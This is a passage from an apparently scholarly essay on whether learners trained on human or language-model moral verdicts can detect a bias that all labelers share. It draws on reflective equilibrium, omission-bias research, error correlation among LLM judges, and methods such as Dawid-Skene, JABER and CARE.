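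There is some evidence that the same habits of judgment appear in both settings. Irikefe cites an experiment by Kahane and colleagues in which people who endorsed sacrificing one person to save several also tended to be more lenient about business misconduct, such as padding an expense account. The correlation was 0.25, so each measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation is also between two kinds of verdict, so it doesn't establish whether either kind is correct.

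Irikefe's main evidence that intuitions about invented cases are reliable is that they are stable across groups and settings. In a study covering 23 countries and 17 languages, roughly 70% to 90% of participants agreed that a character whose belief was true by luck did not have knowledge. This agreement is evidence that such judgments do not merely reflect a person's culture, but it would not reveal a bias shared by people in all 23 countries.

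Starting from the least disputed moral cases has a similar weakness. If all of those cases are acts of cruelty, trusting the same labelers about omissions assumes that they make no separate error about omissions, which is the point in doubt. Easy cases can help identify a careless labeler, but they provide little evidence about a bias that affects only harder ones.

### Reflective equilibrium

Many moral philosophers correct their judgments without an independent standard, by comparing them with one another and with their other beliefs. John Rawls named this method reflective equilibrium in 1971. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

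*Reflective Equilibrium* (Cath, 2016) describes a method with three stages. A person gathers her initial judgments about a subject, then looks for principles that account for them. Where the two conflict, she revises one or the other, going back and forth until they fit together.

Rawls admitted only "considered" judgments, which people make when they are informed and calm and have no personal stake in the answer. He also left out judgments that people held with little confidence. Knight objects to excluding these hesitant judgments in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*. Someone might have ten hesitant judgments that all support one principle and a single confident judgment that supports a rival. Discarding the hesitant ones would leave only the judgment that favors the rival. A dataset limited to confident verdicts could mislead a learner in the same way.

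In the narrow version of the method, a person looks for principles that fit her initial judgments and changes those judgments only slightly. This can correct some errors. Suppose Dana judges ten pairs of cases, each with an act and a matching omission. She condemns all ten acts and eight of the omissions. The principle that letting harm happen is as wrong as causing it fits 18 of her 20 verdicts, while the principle that only causing harm is wrong fits 12. She would probably adopt the first principle and withdraw the two verdicts that don't fit it.

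If Dana instead excuses all ten omissions, the principle that only causing harm is wrong fits all 20 verdicts, while the principle that causing harm and allowing it are equally wrong fits only 10. If her leniency about omissions is a bias, she has no reason to notice it, and she has a principle that seems to justify it. The more biased verdicts she adds, the better supported that principle will look.

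### How background theories are supposed to help

Wide reflective equilibrium addresses this problem by having a person consider her judgments about cases alongside rival principles, the arguments for each, and background theories from subjects such as psychology and economics. A background theory can give her a reason to discard a judgment that fits with her other moral judgments.

Knight describes an argument of this kind by the philosopher Peter Singer. Many people object to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill several others, but accept diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. Brain imaging showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered personal cases like the footbridge. Singer suggested that people evolved to react strongly to killing at close range because their ancestors could kill that way,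 while killing by diverting a trolley has been possible only for a century or two. He argued that how long a method of killing has existed makes no moral difference, so the stronger reaction to the footbridge deserves no special weight.

Psychology and evolutionary theory might establish where the reaction came from, but they can't establish that its origin makes it a mistake. That depends on Singer's judgment that the age of a method is morally irrelevant, which is a normative assumption, though one most people would accept.

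Background theories also have to do more than restate the original judgments, so the philosopher Norman Daniels required that they rest at least partly on other grounds. Suppose Dana accepts a theory that people excuse omissions because a bystander is less noticeable than an attacker. The theory gives her a new reason to doubt her verdict on the silent host if she has experimental evidence for it, but not if she believes it only because she already thinks that omissions are as bad as acts.

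### Whether coherence can preserve a bias

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that nobody has given a reason to think a person's initial moral beliefs are credible, however strongly she holds them. If those beliefs aren't credible, making them fit together produces a coherent fiction. Cath reports a similar worry that coherence can increase the justification beliefs already have but can't create any.

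Knight replies that reflection uses material from outside a person's starting point, including the views of other people and other societies. Knight also recommends seeking out experiences that offset one's background. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, even if it contained no philosophical argument. These remedies should work best for biases that vary between people or that psychologists have already identified, and less well for a bias that everyone shares and nobody suspects.

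Reflection may be less effective than its defenders hope. Knight cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Knight replies that philosophers who know about such findings can compensate for them, but they can do so only after someone has run the experiment and they have decided which order to trust.

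How much of this a learner could do depends on the version of reflective equilibrium. On a conservative reading, a person's initial judgments and her confidence in them determine the result. The philosopher Michael DePaul remarked that "perhaps a machine" could then do the rest. Someone would first have to define a good fit between judgments and principles. Beisbart, Betz and Brun proposed a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021) and noted that there had been almost no earlier attempts.

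DePaul preferred a radical reading, in which new arguments and experiences can change a person's mind in ways that her starting judgments don't determine. On this reading, a learner would have to know how Dana would respond to arguments she has never heard. Her verdicts on the cases in a dataset don't contain that information.

Reflection may also lead to more than one answer. Rawls accepted that the course of someone's reflection could affect the principles she ends up with. Suppose an error is a verdict that a labeler would withdraw on reflection. The same verdict could then be an error if she read one argument first and correct if she started with another. Even if the learner could predict all her possible conclusions, it would need a rule for choosing among them.

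### Disagreement as perspective

Reflective equilibrium can lead different people to different conclusions. Some researchers who study data labeling think learners should expect such differences and keep them. For *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) searched 30,897 papers published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and reviewed the 346 that dealt substantially with how people label data. They argue that researchers too often treat disagreement as noise when it reflects real differences in culture and experience, a mistake they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy.

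Some differences between raters are hard to call errors. Annotators are more likely to flag hate speech that targets their own racial group. Studies of street safety find that men's ratings miss risks that women experience. If a street is more dangerous for women, averaging men's and women's ratings produces a number that is inaccurate for both groups.

The Dawid-Skene model treats labelers as noisy sensors and assumes that each case has one correct label. If 40% of labelers condemn the silent host and 60% do not, the model implies that at least 40% are mistaken, even if all of them gave considered views. A learner that took the perspectivist approach would instead estimate the values of each person or group and report the spread. The recorded rates of 70% and 40% for the two hosts might then already be the answer, with no bias to remove.

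But Munir and colleagues still need some idea of error. They warn that workers who check labels suggested by an AI model tend to approve any plausible suggestion, because disagreeing takes more effort. They also describe workers who give the answer they think the client wants, for fear of losing pay. Both kinds of verdict are defective because they differ from what the workers would say if they judged independently and honestly. So under perspectivism there is still a hidden value to recover, but a separate one for each labeler.

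This makes the statistical problem harder. If there is one correct verdict for everybody, Ben's and Cal's answers are evidence about whether Ada erred, but if each person has a separate correct verdict, their answers may show only that Ada is different. The approach also can't detect a bias that everyone shares, because it relies on disagreement. A review that groups papers by theme can show that identity affects labels in many tasks, but not how much disagreement comes from perspective and how much from carelessness.

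### Preferences that people construct

A labeler might be honest and still have no settled view to report. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, drew on two decades of research to argue that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, rather than recalling an answer they already had. Simon and colleagues (2008) repeated a comparison from this literature, that forming a preference is more like architecture than archaeology.

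Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two ways of asking that should be equivalent produce systematically different answers. In the classic example, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a poor chance of a large one. But when asked to price each bet, many of the same people give the second a higher price. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if how a person ranks the options depends on how they are asked.

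The same could be true of moral verdicts. Suppose 40% of labelers condemn the silent host when they read his story alone, and 60% condemn him when they have just read about the host who hands over the glass. A learner looking for errors would try to find the rate that the labelers' values imply and treat any deviation from it as bias. If labelers construct their verdicts, there may be no such rate independent of how the question is presented.

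This problem differs from a lack of identifiability. In the epidemic example, a definite number of people caught the disease, even if it can't be worked out from the case counts. On this view, the learner would be trying to estimate a number that doesn't exist.

Reversals in a preference dataset don't settle whether people had a stable view underneath. Perhaps 50% of labelers have values that condemn the silent host, and the two ways of asking shift the rate by 10 points in opposite directions. Or perhaps the true rate is 60%, and reading the story on its own lowers it by 20 points. Both accounts fit the two recorded rates as well as Slovic's does.

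Slovic also said only that people "often" construct preferences. Few people have to work out on the spot whether torturing babies for fun is wrong. Ronzoni and Valentini discuss this example in connection with moral beliefs that seem to need no further justification. Construction is probably more common when a case is unfamiliar or the considerations are closely balanced.

If labelers do construct their verdicts, the learner should record how each question was presented and not treat the answers as measurements of one underlying value. Its designers could still give more weight to some verdicts, such as those from people who saw both stories side by side and had time to think. But they would have to argue that comparison and reflection are a good way to form a view, since they could no longer say that these uncover the view a labeler had all along.

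### What would count as a corrected verdict

Suppose Dana has learned every relevant fact, reflected for as long as she likes, and heard the best arguments on both sides. She still thinks the silent host did nothing wrong. Whether a learner should correct her verdict depends on what makes a moral verdict correct.

A moral realist thinks there are moral facts independent of what anyone believes, so Dana could still be mistaken. The corrected verdict is whichever one is true, and her reflection is at best evidence of it. Knight notes that some realists use reflective equilibrium this way. Ronzoni and Valentini similarly treat intuitions as possible but uncertain reflections of an independent moral reality.

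The realist needs some reason to think that verdicts respond to moral facts. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that physicists have to assume physical facts to explain their observations, but that a person's moral sensibility is enough to explain their moral judgments, without assuming any moral facts. If Harman was right, labelers could agree because they share a sensibility, and the hidden label that the Dawid-Skene model infers could be a product of that sensibility.

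Nicholas Sturgeon replied that people often wouldn't think an act was wrong if it weren't. For the act to be acceptable, something else about it would have to be different, and people would often notice the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is less clear how this reply would apply to invented cases, which make up much of the data that moral learners use.

Constructivists think moral truths depend on the outcome of some suitable process of reasoning or agreement. If the process is each person's own reflection, Dana's verdict is already correct, and a moral error is just a verdict she would withdraw. If the process is agreement under fair conditions, as in Rawls's theory of justice, her verdict could be wrong, because people who didn't know whether they would be host or guest might well insist on a duty to warn. Either way, the learner has to know which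 process counts before it can use the verdicts to predict the outcome.

Expressivists hold that calling an act "wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval and does not describe a moral fact. They can still object that a labeler misread the story or has conflicting attitudes. They can also say that Dana is mistaken, which expresses their own disagreement with her, but they don't think she has failed to detect a moral fact. An engineer who programs a learner to raise the omission's 40% to match the act's 70% is taking a moral position, just as a labeler does by marking the silent host "wrong."

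## Whether labelers share their errors

Suppose each case has a correct verdict, whichever moral theory determines it. The Dawid-Skene model treats agreement as evidence of that verdict because it assumes labelers' mistakes coincide only by chance. If labelers share a bias, the model's estimates can be badly wrong with nothing in the verdicts to show it.

### When the common view is mistaken

Suppose three labelers grew up with the same moral outlook, which implies a verdict, C, on every case. Each labeler tries to report C but sometimes slips. Their slips are independent, and their accuracies in reporting C are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. But C itself is wrong on 20% of cases, and slips are as common on those cases as on the rest.

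The most careful labeler gives the correct verdict if she reports C when C is correct, or if she slips when C is mistaken. Her true accuracy is therefore

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The same calculation gives 0.68 and 0.62 for the other two labelers. A learner that fits the Dawid-Skene model will estimate the three labelers' accuracies as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, because C is the hidden label that explains why they agree.

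No verdict would change if the 20% were some other number. Suppose C condemns half of the cases. The probability that all three labelers say "wrong" is then

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.255,

and the other seven combinations of verdicts have similar formulas. The 20% appears in none of them, because labelers respond to C and the correct verdict affects them only through C. These possibilities are therefore observationally equivalent:

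| Share of cases on which C is mistaken | True accuracies | Dawid-Skene estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.74, 0.68, 0.62 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |

The bottom row is the mirror-image solution produced by swapping the labels. If we assume that labelers beat chance on average, we can rule out that row and every share of 50% or more. Any share below 50% remains possible, so the most careful labeler's true accuracy could be anywhere from just above 0.5 to 0.9.

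The mistakes could all concern one kind of case. If a fifth of the cases are wrongful omissions and C excuses all of them, the accuracies are still 0.74, 0.68 and 0.62. With a thousand labelers like these, the learner could work out C almost perfectly. It would then judge 80% of the cases correctly and misjudge every wrongful omission.

Real labelers share some errors but not others. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, analyzes a closely related problem, in which a learner ranks trained classifiers by how often each agrees with the majority of them. The proofs also apply to labelers if we ignore random slips and consider only each labeler's settled verdict on each case. The majority can be wrong only where at least half of the labelers are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the average labeler's. If the average labeler's settled verdicts are wrong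 on 5% of cases, the majority's are wrong on at most 10%. Many labelers with different biases therefore do little harm to the majority verdict, but it reproduces any bias that most of them share.

Nikolaou also shows what disagreement with the majority measures when there are two possible verdicts. A labeler's rate of disagreement equals

the labeler's error rate + the majority's error rate − 2 × the share of cases on which both are wrong.

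Suppose the majority is wrong on 20% of cases. A labeler who is never wrong would disagree with the majority 20% of the time, while one who always follows it would never disagree. A learner that trusts labelers more the more often they agree with the majority would therefore give the follower more weight than the labeler who is never wrong.

### How widely people share omission bias

Omission bias is a useful test because psychologists have measured it many times. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a preregistered meta-analysis of 49 effects in 21 samples, estimates the gap between judgments of acts and omissions at g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), where g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.45 means a randomly chosen rating of a harmful act is harsher than a randomly chosen rating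 of the matching omission about 62% of the time. The ends of the interval correspond to 54% and 71%.

The gap was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions about what to do, so it may be somewhat above 0.45 for moral verdicts. But tests for publication bias gave mixed results, with some signs that studies finding a gap were more likely to be published. The estimate also seems sensitive to method, since Yeung reported g = 0.80 from the same number of samples and articles in an earlier abstract from the same project, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*.

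An average gap doesn't show how many people have the bias. Everyone might be more lenient about omissions by 0.45 standard deviations, or half of people might be more lenient by 0.9 and the rest not at all. If only half of the labelers have the bias, their verdicts on omissions will agree with one another more than the Dawid-Skene model allows, and the learner can at least discover that there are two groups. If everyone has the bias to the same degree, the verdicts won't contain this pattern, and the learner will have no sign of the bias.

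The gap also depends on the offense. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports how wrong people rated many kinds of violation, each committed by action in one version and by omission in another. Among ten of these, the omission always had the lower average rating, and the difference was statistically significant for all but marijuana use. Ratings for omissions were about 41% lower for causing injury, but only 19% lower for littering. A learner that measured the bias on littering and applied the same correction to injury would correct too little.

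In a poster on the same meta-analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman tentatively suggested that the gap shrinks when different people judge the act and the omission, when the decision-maker has a lot of responsibility for the victim, or when no clear harm follows. A host is responsible for a guest, so the bias might be weaker for the silent host than for a silent stranger.

Some populations may not have omission bias. *Small-scale utilitarianism* describes an experiment with trolley problems among Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua. The paper concludes that they probably judge harm by direct contact more harshly than other harm, as people in industrialized countries do, but that they show no omission bias. Finding no effect in a few experiments is weak evidence that the bias is absent, though the paper cites earlier research that suggested the same about another small-scale population.

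Societies also differ in how much weight people give to intentions. According to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Indigenous iTaukei Fijians on Yasawa Island judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. Drawing attention to a character's thoughts changed iTaukei judgments more than other people's, which suggests that the iTaukei don't normally focus on thoughts when judging an action.

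These differences make it less likely that all people share the same moral biases. They help little when a dataset comes from one online forum, whose users may share a bias that people elsewhere lack. A learner with labelers from Nicaragua and North America could detect that the two groups treat omissions differently, but it could not determine whether North Americans are too lenient about omissions or Nicaraguans too harsh.

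### Why "bias" is a disputed word

People disagree about whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it, and also about whether experiments hold everything else constant.

Outside the laboratory, someone who fails to prevent harm may not have noticed the danger, may have had too little time, or may have faced a large cost. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* describes an experiment on generosity designed to remove these factors. Participants had the same options and default in both conditions, knew the situation in advance, had plenty of time, and could act by clicking a button. Most moral stories are less tightly controlled, so a labeler may reasonably treat an omission as weaker evidence of bad intent.

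In the story of the two hosts, both men want the guest to fall ill, so this reasoning doesn't apply. A labeler might still excuse the silent host out of a habit of giving people the benefit of the doubt. That would be a mistake, and she would probably correct it on rereading. But her verdict would be the same as that of a labeler who believes allowing harm is less bad than causing it.

As *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains, saving the greater number in standard trolley problems always requires action. Someone who refuses to push a man off a bridge may be following a moral rule against sacrificing people, or may prefer to do nothing whatever the stakes. Researchers can separate these motives by adding dilemmas in which doing nothing saves more people. Without such dilemmas, they may mistake obedience to a moral rule for omission bias.

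### AI labelers

Language models now supply much of the labeled data that people once did. Most of these models learn from similar text, and a model trained on people's verdicts can also learn their biases. Models from competing companies may therefore make the same mistakes, which would make them less useful as checks on one another.

Nikolaou explains how a bias passes to every model at once. Suppose the bias leads 30% of the people who would otherwise condemn an omission to record "not wrong," and nobody makes the opposite mistake. If 70% of people would condemn an omission without the bias, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% will record it as wrong. Any model that accurately predicts the more common verdict will then predict "not wrong." All such models will agree, and testing them on more verdicts with the same bias will make them look correct.

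There is some direct evidence that models share this leaning. Lee and colleagues found omission bias in all eight language models they tested, though its size varied considerably. Prompting the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but that is an improvement only if the leaning was a mistake.

Researchers have measured shared errors much more precisely on tasks with an answer key. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Survey statisticians have a formula for how many independent judges would provide as much information as a group of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

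effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The effective number of independent judges among *k* judges is *k* if their errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they all make exactly the same errors. Kohli found an average correlation of *r* = 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges.

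All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models were unanimous on 319 items and right on about 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Shared difficulty (some items are hard for everyone) explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%.

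Better statistical methods didn't help much. Across this task and three others, the Dawid-Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

Kohli's answer key was the majority label from 100 people, so a model that made the same mistake as most of them would be marked correct. The figure of 2.18 therefore reflects errors that the models share with one another but not with most people. It doesn't measure biases that people and models have in common, which are the main worry for moral verdicts.

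*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) tested newer models on a different task. It asked models which of two AI responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. The main group was five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, which the study counted as ten judges. The study also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three frontier models from different companies.

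| Judges | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | Relation between two sentences | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Ten open-weight judges | Better of two responses | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Three frontier models | Better of two responses | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | Better of two responses | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The three frontier models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Frontier models from different companies had about the same error correlation as three models from Google. Frontier and open-weight models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07, so a mixed group contained more independent evidence. However, the mixed group's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three frontier models.

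None of these tasks required moral verdicts. In the closest one, the ten open-weight judges judged which response was safer, and they were equivalent to 2.89 independent judges. Judges could share more or fewer errors on moral questions.

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures how uncertain the judges' average error rate is and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. When they concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while majority verdicts became less reliable.

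More basically, calculating the correlation requires knowing which answers are wrong. For the three labelers who report C, the effective number is 3 if C is never mistaken and about 2.0 if C is mistaken on 20% of cases, but their verdicts are the same either way. Researchers can measure shared errors about sentences because they have an answer key, but for moral verdicts they can measure only agreement, which can result from either accuracy or shared error.

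### Checking a label again

When engineers doubt a label, they often have someone review it. In *JABER* (November 2026), Yang, Liwang and colleagues studied when this helps. Their system, also called JABER, decides after each review whether to accept the label, review it again, get a new one, or refer the case for a final decision. It tracks the probability of each combination of two hidden facts: whether the label is correct and whether a bias favoring it is active.

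Their model of a reviewer uses log-odds, where a 50% chance is 0 and an 80% chance is about 1.39. The reviewer's skill adds *w* to the log-odds of approving a correct label and subtracts *w* for an incorrect one. A bias toward the label adds *d* in both cases. With *w* = 1.39, an unbiased reviewer approves 80% of correct labels and 20% of incorrect ones. If *d* is twice *w*, a biased reviewer's log-odds of approving an incorrect label are −*w* + 2*w* = *w*, so the reviewer approves 80% of incorrect labels.

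Yang and colleagues prove that repeated review can't then separate a correct label without bias from an incorrect label with it. Suppose the learner starts out 70% confident that a label is correct and thinks there is a 40% chance that the bias is active. If reviewers keep approving the label 80% of the time, the learner can rule out the other two combinations, but its confidence will settle at

(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 78%,

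and stay there however many reviews it collects.

A learner that ignores the bias does much worse. It multiplies its odds by 4 for each approval and divides them by 4 for each rejection, so after eight approvals and two rejections it is 99.99% confident. Yang and colleagues prove that if the label is incorrect and the bias is stronger than the reviewer's skill, such a learner becomes certain of the wrong answer as reviews accumulate.

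An exact match between the two explanations would be a coincidence, but a near match is almost as bad. When they are already close, halving the gap between them makes each review about a quarter as informative. Something like this happened on LLMBar, a test of how well language models judge AI responses. In its deliberately misleading part, later reviews supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. On a dataset about search relevance, support was 17 percentage points higher for correct labels than for incorrect ones, so repeated review isn't always useless.

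Fresh labels can work when review fails. A fresh labeler judges the case from scratch, and the learner compares the answer with the existing label. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, fresh labels provide evidence for the true explanation unless the bias is as strong relative to skill in fresh labelers as it is in reviewers. If fresh labelers have the same skill as reviewers but half the bias, they agree with a correct label 80% of the time when the bias is inactive and with an incorrect label 50% of the time when it is active. Enough fresh labels will reveal the difference. If they have the full bias, both figures are 80% and fresh labels are no better than reviews.

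Whether labelers share errors in moral verdicts depends on where the bias comes from. Reviewers might approve "not wrong" for the silent host because the label is already there and seems plausible. In that case, fresh labelers who never see the label could expose the mistake. But if people excuse him because silence seems less bad than action, fresh labelers will have the same reaction.

In Yang and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, fresh labeling failed on a claim about the publication date of *The Hobbit*. The researchers gave both the reviewer and the fresh labeler a background note whose date was off by one day, and both supported the wrong label. JABER estimated that this label had a 76% chance of being correct, but it also flagged the note as a possible influence, so it referred the case to a model that looked up the evidence independently and got the answer right. No comparable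 source can settle whether the silent host did wrong.

Interpreting reviews with JABER also requires knowing how strong the reviewers' skill and bias are. For the fact-checking experiment, Yang and colleagues estimated these from 16 claims with known answers.

### Separating quality from shared confounders

A shared bias should be easier to find if it affects some judges more than others. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model such biases directly and claim that their method can separate them from true quality without known answers. This method is the best available reply to the argument that shared errors cannot be detected.

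CARE treats each judge's scores as the result of several hidden factors. One is the true quality of the item, and the others are confounders, such as the length of a response, that influence several judges at once. The basic version, CARE-SVD, works in three steps:

1. Calculate how each pair of judges' scores are related once the other judges' scores are taken into account.
2. Split these relationships into a few direct links between particular judges and a remainder that a small number of hidden factors can explain.
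3. Divide the remainder into separate factors, each with a list of loadings that shows how strongly each judge responds to it.

In one test, Zhao and colleagues combined scores from ten language models, two people and two simple programs, including one whose scores depended on the length of the answer. CARE found a factor for quality, on which the capable models and both people had substantial loadings. It found a separate factor for length, with loadings of 0.74 for the length-based program, 0.60 for one small language model, and less than 0.1 for each person.

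CARE also did well on real datasets. Its average error on six scoring tasks was 17% lower than simple averaging's. On one set of comparisons between AI responses, CARE-Tensor, a version for yes-or-no judgments, chose correctly 77.9% of the time, compared with 70.1% for majority vote and 55.1% for the Dawid-Skene model. To get these results, Zhao and colleagues used known answers for 15% of each dataset to choose CARE's settings.

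The method can recover factors, but it needs another rule to identify which one represents quality. CARE-SVD chooses the factor with the strongest shared variation, on the grounds that quality influences all judges while confounders are usually weaker or limited to a few. This choice gave the lowest error on every scoring dataset where CARE found more than one factor. Zhao and colleagues also suggest choosing the factor whose loadings are most evenly spread, or the one that best matches a small set of human ratings.

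A moral bias common to every judge could make all three rules fail. It might cause the strongest shared variation and affect judges evenly, and if people share it, human ratings would agree with it. The first of these failures occurred in Zhao and colleagues' simulations, where CARE-SVD's accuracy fell toward chance when a confounder dominated the relationships between pairs of judges.

CARE-SVD may also be unable to find such a bias as a separate factor. Its proof assumes that the loadings for different factors are orthogonal, which means that if each judge's loading on quality is multiplied by that judge's loading on the confounder, the products sum to zero. For example, three judges with quality loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and confounder loadings of 0.3, −0.4 and 0 meet this condition, because 0.24 − 0.24 + 0 = 0. But if every judge responds positively to quality and the bias pushes every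 judge in the same direction, all the products are positive and can't sum to zero. The proof tolerates small departures from this condition, but a strong bias common to all competent judges is a large one. In the extreme case of the three labelers who report C, C is the only factor to find.

CARE-Tensor doesn't need orthogonal loadings. It uses three groups of judges, as the Dawid-Skene model uses three labelers, and assumes that the groups err independently once quality and the confounder are fixed. It can then sort cases into four kinds, one for each combination of quality and confounder, as long as judges respond differently to each kind. If every labeler excuses all omissions, wrongful and harmless omissions receive the same verdicts, so no method can distinguish them from the verdicts alone.

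When the four kinds can be told apart, the learner still has to decide which two are wrong. Suppose people react strongly to vivid stories, and labelers condemn cases at these rates:

| Kind of case | Share of verdicts that say "wrong" |
|---|---|
| Vivid and wrong | 90% |
| Vivid and harmless | 60% |
| Undramatic and wrong | 40% |
| Undramatic and harmless | 5% |

CARE-Tensor could recover the four rates but not the descriptions in the left-hand column. By default, it scores each kind along the strongest shared direction and treats the two highest as positive. With these rates, it would probably label both vivid kinds wrong and both undramatic kinds harmless, sorting them by vividness instead of wrongness. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem in their simulation with a dominant confounder. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate there only because they used a small set of known answers to identify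 the groups.

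## Whether inconsistent verdicts expose a bias

A learner can't detect a bias that every labeler shares by comparing labelers with one another, but it may be able to by comparing their verdicts on the same case under different conditions. If people condemn the silent host under one wording of the question and excuse him under another, something other than their values is probably influencing their answers.

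### What two wordings can establish

Let f stand for how a case is presented, including the wording of the question, the cases that came before it and the occasion. The equation for the observed rate becomes

p(x, f) = v(x) + b(x, f).

The rate that labelers' values imply, v(x), doesn't depend on f, because the equation assumes that presentation makes no moral difference. For two presentations of one case,

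p(x, f₁) − p(x, f₂) = b(x, f₁) − b(x, f₂).

The values cancel, so the learner can measure the difference between the two biases without knowing v. It can't measure either bias alone, because adding 10 points to v(x) and subtracting 10 from the bias under every presentation would leave all the observed rates unchanged.

Suppose researchers randomly divide a large number of labelers into two groups. They ask one group whether the silent host did something wrong, and 60% answer "yes." They ask the other group whether his behavior was acceptable, and 55% answer "yes," so 45% condemn him. If the two questions are equivalent, bias must account for the 15-point gap. At least one rate must then be off by 7.5 points or more, because two rates that were each closer to the truth than that would differ by less than 15 points.

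| Rate implied by labelers' values | Bias when asked about "wrong" | Bias when asked about "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −15 points |
| 52.5% | +7.5 points | −7.5 points |
| 45% | +15 points | 0 |
| 80% | −20 points | −35 points |

All four rows fit the verdicts equally well. Averaging the two rates gives 52.5%, which is correct only if the two wordings bias the verdicts by equal amounts in opposite directions. In the bottom row, labelers are much too lenient under both wordings, so the gap between the rates reflects only a small part of the error.

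Testing more wordings can raise the lower bound on the bias. If a third wording produced a rate of 30%, the rates would span 30 points, and at least one would be off by 15 points or more. But testing more wordings can't set an upper bound, because a bias that is the same under every wording adds nothing to the span.

Inconsistency is more informative if the learner already has a limit on the bias. Suppose no wording shifts the rate by more than 10 points. The 60% rate then puts v between 50% and 70%, and the 45% rate puts it between 35% and 55%, so v must lie between 50% and 55%. The verdicts would also refute a limit of 7 points, since no value of v is within 7 points of both rates, but they could never confirm a limit.

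These calculations make the normative assumption that the wording is morally irrelevant. Some people may call an act "acceptable" if they would tolerate it, even if they think it was wrong. If 15% of labelers think of the host's silence this way, then 60% and 45% are both accurate answers to different questions.

### Order and wording effects among philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. One kind of pair contrasted snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. Order influenced all the groups by similar amounts, even though philosophers should be good at ignoring irrelevant features of a case.

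The order of the cases also influenced which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of the philosophers who saw the cases in one order, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw them in the other order. A person who chooses principles to fit her judgments, as reflective equilibrium recommends, could therefore build an order effect into her principles. This result is less secure than the effect on judgments, because the researchers didn't replicate it in a larger study.

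For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for diverting a runaway boxcar from five people toward one was 3.2 when that case came first. When it followed a case of pushing or dropping someone into the boxcar's path, the average was 4.2, past the neutral point of 4. The rating for pushing someone changed much less, from 5.5 when that case came first to 5.2 when it came second.

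Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order effects were no smaller. Claimed expertise or a previously stable opinion didn't reduce the effects either.

The study also tested whether wording affected philosophers' choices. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people without intervention, and there are two possible programs. One saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved. If the wording is irrelevant, at least one of these rates differs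 from the correct rate by 23.5 points or more.

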